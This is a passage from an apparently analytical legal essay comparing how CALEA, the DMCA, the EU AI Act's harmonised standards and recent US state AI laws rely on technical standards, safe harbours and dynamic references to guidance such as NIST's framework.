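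The FCC made this relief difficult to obtain. A carrier must show that it has examined every possible solution, including paying an outside company to manage its wiretaps, and that all of them would cause significant difficulty or expense. It cannot rely only on the lack of an industry standard. The FCC considers a carrier's resources, so a small rural company might need to examine only one genuine solution.

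Under section 108, a court can enforce the duty if compliance is reasonably achievable with available technology, or "would have been reasonably achievable if timely action had been taken". A carrier that delayed therefore cannot defend itself by saying it lacks suitable equipment. The court must also find that the police have no reasonable alternative, such as using another carrier's facilities.

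The power to extend deadlines was much narrower. Under section 107(c), set out in the U.S. Code's *Technical requirements and standards; extension of compliance date* (2021), it covered only equipment that carriers had installed or proposed to install before 25 October 1998, so carriers could not use extensions to delay compliance for newer technology. Each extension could last no more than two years.

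### Broadband and internet calls

In 2005 the FCC decided that CALEA also applied to broadband providers with their own networks and to internet telephone services that connect to the ordinary telephone system. The D.C. Circuit upheld this extension in June 2006, according to the Congressional Research Service (2008). The duty came to cover new kinds of network without Congress amending the law.

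The FCC gave all these companies until 14 May 2007 to comply. It refused to make the deadline depend on the completion of standards, although some newer broadband technologies had none yet. It argued that a single fixed date would encourage carriers, manufacturers and the police to find solutions quickly. A trigger clause tied to the standards would have let the companies postpone the duty by taking longer to finish them.

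The same order shows a weakness of the repair procedure. Law enforcement agencies considered the published standards for packet networks deficient but had not filed a petition against them. The FCC had concluded in 1999 that it had no authority to set standards without a petition, so it left the matter to industry. A poor standard can remain a safe harbour until somebody has the motive and resources to challenge it, which the FBI had but a small consumer group might not.

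### Did the standard make networks less secure?

One objection to treating CALEA as a model is that its standard aided surveillance at the expense of security. An intruder who gains control of a built-in wiretap function can use it to spy on customers. In November 2024 the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said that hackers linked to China had broken into several telecommunications companies and copied information that law enforcement had requested under court orders.

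CALEA does include some privacy and security protections. Section 105 allows interception on a carrier's switching premises only with legal authorisation and the active involvement of one of the carrier's employees. When the FCC extended the act to broadband, it set an earlier deadline for the security rules than for the wiretap functions. Anyone may also petition the FCC to narrow a standard that exposes too much information.

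These safeguards only partly answer the objection. An intruder may be able to bypass the employee, and the civil liberties group that asked the FCC to narrow J-STD-025 lost. But the objection applies more strongly to the duty Congress chose than to the procedure for writing and correcting standards, because Congress could have attached the same procedure to a duty to protect telephone networks from intruders.

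### Standard technical measures in copyright law

The DMCA uses standards in almost the reverse way. Section 512 protects online companies from paying damages when their users infringe copyright. It covers companies that transmit, temporarily store, host or link to material. To qualify, all of them must have a policy of terminating repeat infringers' accounts, and must accommodate "standard technical measures" and not interfere with them.

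A standard technical measure is a tool that copyright owners use to identify or protect their works. One candidate is fingerprinting, used here to spot copyrighted songs or films among uploaded files. As the U.S. Copyright Office (2022) explains in a letter to two senators, a tool qualifies only if it meets all of these conditions:

- It developed from a "broad consensus" of copyright owners and service providers, in an open, fair and voluntary process involving several industries.
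- Anyone can obtain it on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.
- It does not impose substantial costs on service providers or substantial burdens on their systems.

The congressional committees urged the parties to begin talks quickly and cited DVD copy protection as an example of successful cooperation. But film companies owned major patents on DVD players, which forced manufacturers to negotiate. Copyright owners had no comparable power over websites, so the example was a poor guide to the internet.

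The Copyright Office reported in 2020 that nobody had designated any standard technical measure. In 2022 it asked for public comments and received 57. A few commenters argued that existing fingerprinting or web-crawling tools qualified, but most believed nothing did.

Copyright owners blamed the platforms' incentives for the lack of standard technical measures. A platform can qualify for the safe harbour when no such measure exists, but once one does, the platform must accommodate it or risk losing protection. Platforms can also block a measure by withholding the consensus that the law requires. A platform that has developed a good tool may prefer to keep it private or choose who can use it.

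Technology companies and some other commenters replied that online services had become too varied for common measures, and that voluntary tools worked better. Some voluntary tools have succeeded, which supports their argument. But small creators complained that platforms share those tools mainly with large rights holders, and the tools' success does not resolve that complaint. Open licensing terms would prevent this kind of exclusion. Other small creators feared that more automated tools would wrongly remove their work.

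### Proposed repairs to the DMCA

The U.S. Copyright Office recommended that Congress change the definition in three ways. Congress should make clear that consensus means substantial agreement among the industries directly affected, so that photographers, for example, could not block a measure for sound recordings. It should allow the parties to designate an existing tool even if one company had developed it. It should list factors for judging whether a measure is too costly. The Office's web page *Standard Technical Measures and Section 512* still listed these recommendations in July 2026.

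The changes would make agreement easier but would not give platforms an incentive to agree. The Office acknowledged that groups on either side could still block a measure. Some commenters suggested a milder penalty than losing the safe harbour, or a reward for cooperating. The Office thought these incentives might be worth exploring, but nobody had offered a concrete proposal.

A more ambitious bill, the SMART Copyright Act of 2022, would have had the Copyright Office designate technical measures every three years. In a letter published by the R Street Institute, a think tank, 32 organisations, companies and academics opposed it, arguing that it would upset the DMCA's balance between innovation and copyright protection.

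The Copyright Office did not want the job either, saying it lacked the staff, money and breadth of technical expertise. It also took seriously warnings that official measures could soon become obsolete or lead platforms to adopt a required minimum instead of improving their own tools.

### Comparing the two designs

| Question | CALEA | DMCA |
|---|---|---|
| Who brings the parties together? | Industry bodies write the standard, and the Attorney General must consult them | Nobody has a duty to do so |
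| Whose agreement does a standard need? | One industry association or standards body | A broad consensus of copyright owners and service providers |
| Who gains from delay? | Carriers save money if they win more time, but risk fines if they do not | Platforms keep their protection without an extra condition |
| What applies without a standard? | The full wiretap duty | The other conditions of the safe harbour |
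| Who can correct a weak standard? | The FCC, after a petition from anyone | No agency has this power |

CALEA and the DMCA both use safe harbours, but they give companies opposite incentives to develop standards. Telephone companies had a reason to finish their standard because CALEA imposes a duty on them and protects those that follow a standard. The DMCA already offers platforms protection, which a standard would make harder to keep, so they had a reason not to start developing one.

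Other differences made agreement easier under CALEA. Telephone networks were much more alike than online services are, and the FBI had the resources to press its demands for years. Copyright owners could use the DMCA's procedure to have infringing material removed, which made a standard less urgent. CALEA's rules might not have produced a good copyright standard, but they would have placed a legal duty on platforms while the talks continued.

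The EU's standards for high-risk AI under its AI Act have been late. The Act lets the European Commission write common specifications, a power that partly matches the FCC's role under CALEA. But CALEA also lets outsiders formally petition for a correction, and the FCC answered the petitions on J-STD-025, though it took more than a year.

The FCC's experience also suggests a way to address the Copyright Office's concern about expertise. The FCC decided which functions were missing and left a committee of specialists to write the technical text. An agency with a similar role would still need engineers who could recognise a weak standard, but fewer than it would need to write a new one itself.

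## European harmonised standards for high-risk AI

Like CALEA, the AI Act sets a broad legal duty and relies on a private committee for the technical detail. That committee has so far completed only one standard with legal effect. In July 2026 the EU postponed the duties on high-risk AI, partly because the other standards were missing.

Those duties apply to two groups of AI systems. The first group covers sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act. The second covers products regulated by the safety laws listed in Annex I, where an AI system usually counts as high-risk if it performs a safety function in a product that needs an independent safety check. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, gives examples of high-risk AI, including sorting job applications, scoring exams, deciding who gets a loan and assisting in robotic surgery.

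### From duty to detail

A requirement passes through six steps before a firm can rely on a standard:

1. The AI Act states the requirement in general terms. Articles 9 to 15 deal with the system itself, including its data, human oversight and accuracy. Article 17 requires the provider to have a quality management system, meaning documented procedures for developing, testing and monitoring its AI.
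2. The Commission sends a request to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies. The European Commission asked them for AI standards on ten subjects.
3. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts the standards. National standards bodies appoint its experts, and Commission officials attend as observers without a vote.
4. CEN and CENELEC open the draft to a public enquiry, in which anyone may comment and the national bodies vote. A second, formal vote normally follows.
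5. The Commission assesses the finished standard. If satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal.
6. A provider that follows the listed standard then has a presumption of conformity. An annex to each standard matches its clauses to the articles of the Act that it covers.

The listing works as a static reference, so a revised edition gives no presumption until the Commission lists it as well.

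Some product laws also let manufacturers assess their own products, instead of hiring an outside assessor, if they have applied listed harmonised standards. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, keeps this option for products that contain high-risk AI. But the manufacturer must also have applied harmonised standards, or the Commission's own common specifications, for all the AI requirements. Until standards or specifications cover all of those requirements, these manufacturers need an outside assessor.

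### What Article 15 leaves to the standard

Article 15 requires a high-risk AI system to have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout its life, but sets no numerical thresholds for these. The provider must state the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and must resist outsiders' attempts to manipulate it, for example by corrupting its training data or giving it inputs designed to cause mistakes.

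Even the word "accuracy" needs a definition. Suppose 1,000 people apply for jobs and 100 of them are suitable. The table compares two imaginary screening tools.

| Tool | Suitable applicants accepted | Unsuitable applicants rejected | Correct decisions | Share of suitable applicants found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, which rejects everyone | 0 of 100 | 900 of 900 | 90% | 0% |
| B | 80 of 100 | 780 of 900 | 86% | 80% |

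Tool A is useless even though it makes more correct decisions. A standard on accuracy therefore has to specify how providers should choose a measure, and whether they should calculate it separately for groups such as women and older applicants. A standard on robustness has to specify which faults and attacks providers must test for, and how much performance the system may lose.

No single threshold could suit both exam scoring and surgery, so the committee may find it easier to agree on a procedure for each provider to set its own target. A provider could then choose an easy target and still benefit from the presumption of conformity. To prevent this, the European Commission's checklist for harmonised standards provides that a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices and that its tests should be reproducible.

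Under Article 8, providers must take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art when they meet these requirements. The duty can therefore become stricter as testing and defence methods improve, but the presumption of conformity still depends on following the listed edition of the standard.

### One listed standard since 2023

CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21 in June 2021. The Commission sent its first request for standards in May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act became law, with a deadline of April 2025. In June 2025 it updated the request and extended the deadline to August. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, records that CEN and CENELEC missed both deadlines.

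The committee could not simply adopt an existing international standard on quality management. The Commission found that ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for organisations that develop or use AI, differed from the Act in its purpose and its concept of risk. The Act addresses risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. In February 2025 about a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the draft standards for the AI Act and found problems with their level of technical detail, their scope and how they fitted together.

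In autumn 2025 CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up the work. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that they paused new projects outside the Commission's request and asked JTC 21 to let small groups of experts finish key drafts. They also allowed a standard to be published straight after a successful public enquiry, without the formal vote. According to the newsletter's December 2025 edition, the Commission agreed to assess drafts before the enquiry so that it could object while the text was still easy to change.

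The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned that the faster procedure could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. Supporters replied that it balanced urgency with transparency, because the public enquiry would remain. However, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that if a standard skips the formal vote, the committee will address enquiry comments in the next version. The Commission could therefore list a standard with a real defect that a critic had already pointed out, unless it found the problem in its own assessment.

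The first standard under the AI Act was EN 18286, which covers quality management. CEN and CENELEC approved it in June 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, and published it in July. The Commission then listed it in the Official Journal by Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology rules, gives 14 October as the date it became applicable.

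A provider that follows EN 18286 gains a presumption that its procedures comply with Article 17, but no presumption that its system is accurate or secure. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) therefore exaggerates when it says that the standard "changes everything".

The table shows the main standards and drafts.

| Subject | Article | Standard or draft | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 | prEN 18228 | In development |
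| Bias in data and systems | 10 | prEN 18283 | In development |
| Logging | 12 | prEN 18229-1 | In development |
| Transparency | 13 | prEN 18229-2 | In development |
| Human oversight | 14 | prEN 18229-3 | In development |
| Accuracy and robustness | 15 | Formerly prEN 18229-2 | In development |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | prEN 18282 | Submitted to public enquiry on 7 May 2026 |
| Quality management | 17 | EN 18286:2026 | Listed in October 2026 |

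The structure of the standards has been unsettled. Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's official website on standards, originally listed the draft on accuracy and robustness as the second part of a "trustworthiness framework", but by the time EN 18286 had appeared, the site was using the same number for transparency. JTC 21 has also produced documents outside the ten subjects, including a 2026 standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists and a report on environmentally sustainable AI. Neither gives a presumption of conformity under the Act.

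EN 18286 took about a year to go from public enquiry to the Official Journal. If the cybersecurity draft takes as long from the enquiry date given in iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*, the Commission could list it in spring 2027. Providers would then have seven or eight months to apply it before the first duties begin. Drafts at an earlier stage will leave them less time.

### The Digital Omnibus

The AI Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start of the duties for Annex III uses and 2 August 2027 for Annex I products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed replacing these dates with a trigger clause. The duties would begin after the Commission had decided that enough support (standards, common specifications or guidelines) was available. If it made no such decision, they would begin on a backstop date.

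| Version | Annex III uses | Annex I products |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, 2024 | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Commission proposal, November 2025 | Six months after the decision, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest | Twelve months after the decision, and by 2 August 2028 at the latest |
| Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Parliament and the Council kept the delay but replaced its trigger with fixed dates. The law firm A&O Shearman (2026) lists these dates among the main compromises of the May 2026 negotiations. The resulting regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, is dated 8 July 2026. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the duties for Annex III uses would otherwise have begun.

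In the regulation's recitals, the European Parliament and Council attribute the delay to missing standards and guidance, and to the late creation of national authorities and assessment procedures. They feared these gaps would make compliance too costly to justify keeping the original date. They also tell the Commission to have its support measures ready on time, both for legal certainty and to avoid further delays.

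A fixed date serves both aims better than the trigger would have. Under the proposal, a provider of recruitment software might have had only six months' notice, after a decision whose timing it could not predict. The Commission would also have judged whether its own guidance was good enough. Experts from the regulated industry help to write the standards, so their employers could have gained time if the work went slowly. The proposal's latest possible start dates would have limited that gain, which makes it much safer than New Jersey's smart-gun law.

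One advantage of the trigger was that the duties could have begun sooner if the committee finished early. The fixed dates are the latest dates in the Commission's proposal, so providers get the longest delay it suggested, regardless of when the committee finishes.

### Should the duties have waited?

One argument for waiting is that, without standards, authorities in 27 countries might interpret "appropriate" accuracy differently, and a small company would have to guess which tests would satisfy them. Another is that some products need an independent assessment. If no suitable body is authorised to carry it out, a company could miss the deadline even if its product is safe.

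On the other hand, the presumption of conformity is optional, so a provider could have begun to measure errors, test for attacks and keep records in 2024, when it knew the text of the Act. In the United States, the FCC similarly refused to let broadband companies wait for finished standards. The delay also leaves people who apply for jobs or loans without the Act's protections for another 16 months, although other laws, such as anti-discrimination law, still apply.

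Postponing the duties for high-risk systems will have effects that outlast the delay, because it enlarges the group of systems that may never have to comply. Under Article 111(2), most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin must comply only if their design later changes significantly. If the provider lawfully sold even one unit before that date, later units of the same type and model are also exempt as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but a private bank or recruiter could use an old system indefinitely.

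In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) makes the opposite objection, that the Act requires too much of high-risk systems and the Omnibus did little except give the EU more time. If that is right, even a complete set of standards will not make the duties manageable.

The lack of assessors and authorities is a strong argument for a postponement, and a better one than the missing standards alone, because firms could not remedy it themselves. Lawmakers could have reduced the postponement's lasting downside by keeping August 2026 as the cutoff for exempting systems already sold. Moving the cutoff to the new date rewards firms that bring a system to market just before the duties begin.

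The EU can still postpone a fixed date. It postponed the original dates, which were also fixed, and firms that had prepared for August 2026 learned only weeks beforehand that they would have more time. If the standards are late again, firms may expect another postponement.

### Common specifications

Article 41 provides for common specifications as a fallback, and they give the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards. The Commission can write them only if it has already requested a standard and one of four things happened: no standards organisation accepted the request, the standards were late, they did not adequately address fundamental rights, or they did not comply with the request.

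The missed deadlines seem to satisfy that condition. But Article 41 also requires that no suitable standard is already listed or expected within a reasonable period. The Commission can therefore struggle to step in if a committee always seems close to finishing.

In February 2026, the European Commission told the European Ombudsman that it had no plans for common specifications at that stage. It said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps, and would reconsider if the finished standards proved unsatisfactory. Guidance can help a provider understand Article 15, but following it does not give a presumption of conformity. The Commission's reply also reduced the pressure on JTC 21, because the possibility of common specifications puts pressure on the committee only if it expects the Commission to adopt them.

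The Commission reasonably argued for patience on the grounds that standards reflect the state of the art and a consensus among industry and society. Common specifications written in a hurry could be worse than late standards. Yet the Commission also says it has enough technical expertise to review the standards itself, with help from its Joint Research Centre. It could therefore identify the most important gaps, perhaps in the tests for robustness, and write specifications for those alone. These would not block a better standard later, because the Commission must repeal common specifications once it lists a harmonised standard on the same requirements.

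### Why the general-purpose Code gives no presumption

The AI Act has separate duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind the best-known chatbots. By October 2026 the Commission had not asked for any standards on these duties. Instead, it points providers to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, which it presents as a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards. According to the European Parliament note, however, only harmonised standards offer a presumption of conformity.

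Article 40 attaches the presumption of conformity to standards that the Commission has listed in the Official Journal. Before a standard is listed, CEN and CENELEC must accept a formal request, the national bodies must vote and the Commission must check the result. Independent experts wrote the Code outside this procedure, after consulting companies, civil society and others. A provider may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists, but the AI Office can still ask whether the provider's measures are sufficient. If the presumption applied, the Office would have to start by assuming that they are.

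The Digital Omnibus widened the difference. Previously, the Commission could formally approve a code and give it general validity across the EU. The European Parliament and Council removed this power, and the Commission now only has to publish its assessment of whether the code is adequate. They reasoned that formal approval was not strictly necessary because codes have limited legal effect. The same reasoning applies to the Code on marking AI-generated content.

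A code has weaker legal status than a harmonised standard, but experts can revise it without a standardisation request or votes by national bodies. For models that change every few months, this speed may matter more than legal certainty. Providers of high-risk systems have more reason to want the presumption of conformity, because they must often satisfy customers and assessors in many countries.

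### Are harmonised standards law?

If a firm's compliance with the law depends on a text written by a private committee, the people affected might expect to be able to read that text and challenge it in court. Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice address whether they can.

The first, *James Elliott Construction* (2016), arose from a contract dispute over crushed stone that the company had bought to build a youth centre in Dublin. The building's floors and ceilings cracked because the stone contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell. The dispute involved a harmonised standard for such stone, and Ireland's Supreme Court asked whether the Court of Justice could interpret it. The Court ruled that it could, because the standard's legal effects made it part of EU law even though a private body had written it. The Court also relied on the Commission's role in starting, managing and monitoring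 the standard's development.

After the judgment, the Commission developed guidance on checking standards and moved its listings from the Official Journal's information series to its legislation series. Closer checks give the standards more legitimacy but can delay their listing. The Commission acknowledges that under an earlier system that relied on outside consultants, assessors often rejected standards or sent them back for revision.

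*Public.Resource.Org* (2024) concerned the right to read finished standards. Two non-profit organisations had asked the Commission for access to four harmonised standards, mainly on toys, including chemistry sets. The Commission refused in order to protect the commercial interests of the standards bodies, which sell copies. The Court of Justice overruled the Commission, holding that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing the standards because they formed part of EU law.

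The European Commission accepts that it must disclose listed standards, which now include EN 18286, on request. It argues that drafts, minutes and agendas are different because they have no legal effect. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), a letter to the Commission's president, points out that the Court took no position on such documents. Lack of legal effect is a weak reason for secrecy, because a bill has no legal effect before a parliament passes it either, and the public can most easily influence it at that stage.

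### Who writes the AI standards

The Ombudsman's letter was part of an inquiry into a complaint by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. The group argued that large technology companies dominated JTC 21's work. It wanted the Commission to name the employers of the committee's experts and the clients of those who were consultants, and to publish the committee's minutes.

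The Commission replied that, according to a questionnaire, more than half of JTC 21's experts came from civil society, public authorities or academia, or were independent. It also argued that writing technical standards requires industry's knowledge. Both points have some force, but the figure does not settle the dispute. A head count does not show who attends every meeting or writes most of the text, and an "independent" consultant may have industrial clients. Outsiders cannot easily check these things, because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed an expert, and the code of conduct restricts what participants may reveal about one another.

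Civil society has some influence. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, leads the working group on risk and quality management, and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) leads a task group on inclusiveness. The EU pays for some of civil society organisations' work. Its grants, which cover all subjects and not only AI, average €1.37 million a year for the consumer organisation ANEC and €366,000 for ETUC. These organisations still find the length and cost of the process a serious obstacle.

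The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026. Her *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration. Anjinho concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and that it reviewed the substance of standards properly. But she encouraged it to use the means it has to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and added a series of suggestions, which she cannot force the Commission to follow.

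The committee could be more open without slowing down much. Publishing agendas, minutes and the experts' affiliations would take little technical work, although some companies might speak less frankly. Publishing them would also help outsiders judge whether a weak test was due to a technical limit or a commercial preference.

### If a listed standard proves weak

Suppose a listed standard on robustness requires a certain test, and researchers then publish an attack that the test does not detect. Providers that follow the standard keep their presumption of conformity while it remains listed. The EU's general law on standards allows the European Parliament or a member state to formally object that the standard does not fully meet the legal requirements. The Commission must then decide whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the listing.

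Fewer people can start this procedure than can petition the FCC under CALEA. A researcher or consumer group must either persuade a government or the Parliament to object, or ask the Commission to reconsider.

Under Article 82 of the Act, a national authority can require a provider to correct or withdraw a system that presents a risk, even if the system complies with the rules, without waiting for a new edition of the standard. This power applies to one system at a time, and only after the authority has found the problem, so removing the presumption of conformity for everyone still requires a change to the standard's listing.

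If defences improve instead, no comparable alarm sounds, and a provider can leave a better defence unused until the Commission lists a new edition.

### Products that change after sale

Product standards suit goods, such as toys, whose design stays the same after sale. Critics of the AI Act argue that AI systems can change after sale. A provider may update its software every month, a supplier may replace the general-purpose model inside it, and some systems continue to learn from use. Even an unchanged system may become less reliable. For example, a credit model trained during good years may misjudge applicants in a recession.

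The Act addresses many of these changes. Article 15 requires systems to perform consistently throughout their lives, and providers must monitor their systems after sale. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on that monitoring, including a voluntary template for the provider's plan. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, unless the provider planned and assessed the change in advance. EN 18286 also covers the provider's continuing procedures, including those for maintaining its systems.

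That reply is convincing for systems that providers monitor closely, but other parts of the regime still treat AI as a finished product. Under the Commission's checklist, requirements should cover a product's design and properties, not the firm's competence or resources. For AI, a firm's ability to notice and fix faults may matter as much as test results at the time of sale.

The exemption for older systems is a clearer case, because it depends on whether the design changes. If attackers learn how to defeat an exempt system, it remains exempt, but redesigning it to stop the attacks could make it subject to all the high-risk duties. The provider therefore has a reason to make only small repairs.

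## American AI laws that point to NIST and to best practice

In the EU, a firm gets the presumption of conformity only for the edition of a standard that the Commission has listed. Colorado in 2024 and Texas in 2025 passed laws that could adapt faster, by offering legal protection to firms that follow the current edition of guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. Colorado replaced its law before anyone enforced it. California and New York require the largest AI developers to publish and obey their own safety rules, without naming a particular standard.

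### What NIST's framework asks for

NIST published its *AI Risk Management Framework* in January 2023 as voluntary guidance for any organisation that builds or uses AI. It divides the work into four functions:

- Govern: decide who in the organisation is responsible for the risks of AI, and set policies for them.
- Map: work out what a system is for, where people will use it and whom it could harm.
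- Measure: choose tests and metrics for those risks, and apply them.
- Manage: decide which risks to reduce first, act on them and keep monitoring the system.

A bank that follows the framework would ask whether its loan software might treat some applicants unfairly, measure the software's error rates for different groups, and decide what to do about any gap. The framework sets no maximum acceptable gap. In July 2024 NIST added a *Generative AI Profile*, which applies the framework to systems such as chatbots and lists more than 200 suggested actions for 12 kinds of risk.

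Neither document contains requirements that a firm can clearly meet or fail. That suits voluntary guidance, but it causes problems when a statute protects firms "in compliance" with that guidance. A firm can show that it went through the steps, and the state's lawyers would struggle to prove that it carried them out poorly.

### Colorado's safe harbour

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, important decisions about people, such as those about jobs, loans, housing or insurance. Developers and deployers (the firms that use these systems) had to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination. The act relied on NIST's framework in two places.

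The first was a duty on deployers to run a risk management programme that was reasonable in light of "the latest version" of NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or another recognised framework. ISO/IEC 42001 is the international standard that the European Commission found unsuitable for the AI Act. What was reasonable also depended on the firm's size and the sensitivity of its data, so a small employer could do less than a large bank.

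The second was a safe harbour. A firm that had broken the act had a defence if it met two conditions:

- It had found and corrected the violation through feedback it had encouraged, an internal review, or adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system fail.
- It otherwise complied with a suitable framework. This could be "the latest version" of NIST's framework together with ISO/IEC 42001, another recognised framework at least as strict as the act, or one that the attorney general had designated.

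The firm had to prove both. The defence worked only against the attorney general, so a rejected job applicant could still sue under other laws, such as discrimination laws.

The words "the latest version" made the reference dynamic. If NIST had published better ways to measure bias, the defence would have required more of firms without a vote in Colorado. A weaker edition would also have qualified, because the act required alternative frameworks to be at least as strict as its own rules but the defence set no such condition for NIST's. The attorney general could make rules about the defence and might have used them to fill that gap, but had no express power to reject a new edition.

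### Colorado starts again

The act was due to take effect on 1 February 2026. Governor Jared Polis had signed it with "reservations", according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), an update from the privacy group EPIC. *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026), by the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon, describes two failed attempts to reform the act. In the second, several competing bills failed and the legislature only postponed the effective date to 30 June 2026.

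The AI company xAI sued on 9 April 2026. It argued that the rules on discrimination would force developers to change their models' output to fit the state's views, violating their right to free speech. The US Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) describes this step as the federal government's first move to invalidate a state AI law under a presidential order of December 2025. On 27 April a magistrate judge stayed enforcement.

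In May the Colorado General Assembly passed a replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), and Polis signed it. It drops the duty of reasonable care, the risk management programmes and the defence, and does not mention NIST. Firms must instead tell people when an automated tool will influence an important decision. If the decision goes against someone, the firm must explain the tool's role within 30 days and, on request, offer a review by a trained person as far as this is "commercially reasonable".

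Shook, Hardy & Bacon argue that losing the defence matters less than it seems, because the new duties are clearer. This is convincing for the notices, since it is clear whether a firm has sent one. Like the rules of the Swedish Contracts Act, such duties also depend little on technology, so they should need little updating. But Colorado no longer requires firms to look for bias in their software before anyone complains, and it now leaves discrimination by AI to its general anti-discrimination laws.

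The new law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. Until then, the 2024 act remains in force, but Attorney General Phillip Weiser, the only official who can enforce it, said he would not do so in the summer of 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* (2026). Enforcement of the new law may also start late, because Weiser's office agreed not to enforce either version until the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction, according to Chambers and Partners' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026). xAI can file that request up to 28 days after the state makes its formal rules.

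### Texas gives NIST a smaller role

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA) took effect on 1 January 2026. The text, in the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), mostly prohibits intentional misuse. For example, nobody may design an AI system to encourage suicide or crime, or use one with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. Unequal results for different groups do not by themselves prove that intent.

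A firm is not liable if it discovers its own violation through feedback, through testing, by following a state agency's guidelines, or through an internal review. Only the last involves NIST. A firm that relies on an internal review must substantially comply with "the most recent version" of the *Generative AI Profile* or with another recognised framework. The alternative does not have to be as strict as NIST's, whereas Colorado judged alternatives against its own act.

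This dynamic reference therefore has much less effect than Colorado's would have had. A firm that finds a problem by testing its chatbot does not need to follow a framework to have a defence. Even a firm without a defence can avoid a lawsuit by correcting the violation within 60 days of the attorney general's notice. The defence is also poorly suited to bans on intentional acts, because a company seldom needs a review to learn what it intended. It might, however, help a large company that discovers one of its teams has broken the law.

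### When Washington rewrites the guidance

In July 2025 the White House told NIST, in *America's AI Action Plan*, to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. No improved test or failed safeguard prompted these changes. NIST is part of the Department of Commerce, so a new administration can change its instructions. This weakens the usual argument for a dynamic reference, which is that experts will keep the document up to date.

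Colorado's 2024 act was especially exposed to changes in NIST's framework because the act was meant to prevent discrimination. The framework lists managing harmful bias among the qualities of trustworthy AI. If a revision had removed that guidance too, a firm could have kept its defence while doing less about bias. The firm would still have had the same duty of reasonable care and would still have needed to follow ISO/IEC 42001. A revision could also have deleted references to diversity but kept the tests for bias, so the loss might have been small. The 2026 law ended the problem in Colorado by removing the reference to the framework.

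In Texas, the effect depends on which document NIST changes. The Action Plan names the framework, but the Texas defence depends on the profile, so a new edition of the framework alone would not change the defence. The profile covers bias, the spread of false information and environmental harm, so it contains plenty of the material that the plan targets. Until NIST publishes a new profile, the latest published edition still applies, whatever the White House has asked for.

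The Texas reference switches to a new edition as soon as it appears. The law gives firms no time to adapt, although the word "substantially" might protect a firm that is still updating its procedures. A new edition would not change firms' duties, because Texas uses the profile only in a defence. It would make that defence easier or harder to obtain if it weakened or strengthened the profile.

### California and New York let developers write the rules

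California's Senate Bill 53 became law in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It replaced a more demanding proposal, Senate Bill 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The earlier bill would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, which critics called technically infeasible, according to *California's SB 53*, a guide from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes the new law as an attempt to achieve similar goals through transparency and reporting.

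New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now closely resembles California's frontier AI law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The main duties in both states apply to "large frontier developers", companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10^26 operations. These duties concern catastrophic risks, meaning that a model could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model might help someone make a biological weapon, carry out a cyberattack without human supervision, or escape its developer's control.

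### Describing a standard and meeting one

The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the text of the amended RAISE Act, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must describe in detail how the developer "handles" ten matters, the first of which is "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry consensus best practices". Others include setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applying safeguards, using outside evaluators and protecting unreleased models from theft. California's list is the same, but there the developer must describe how it "approaches" each matter.

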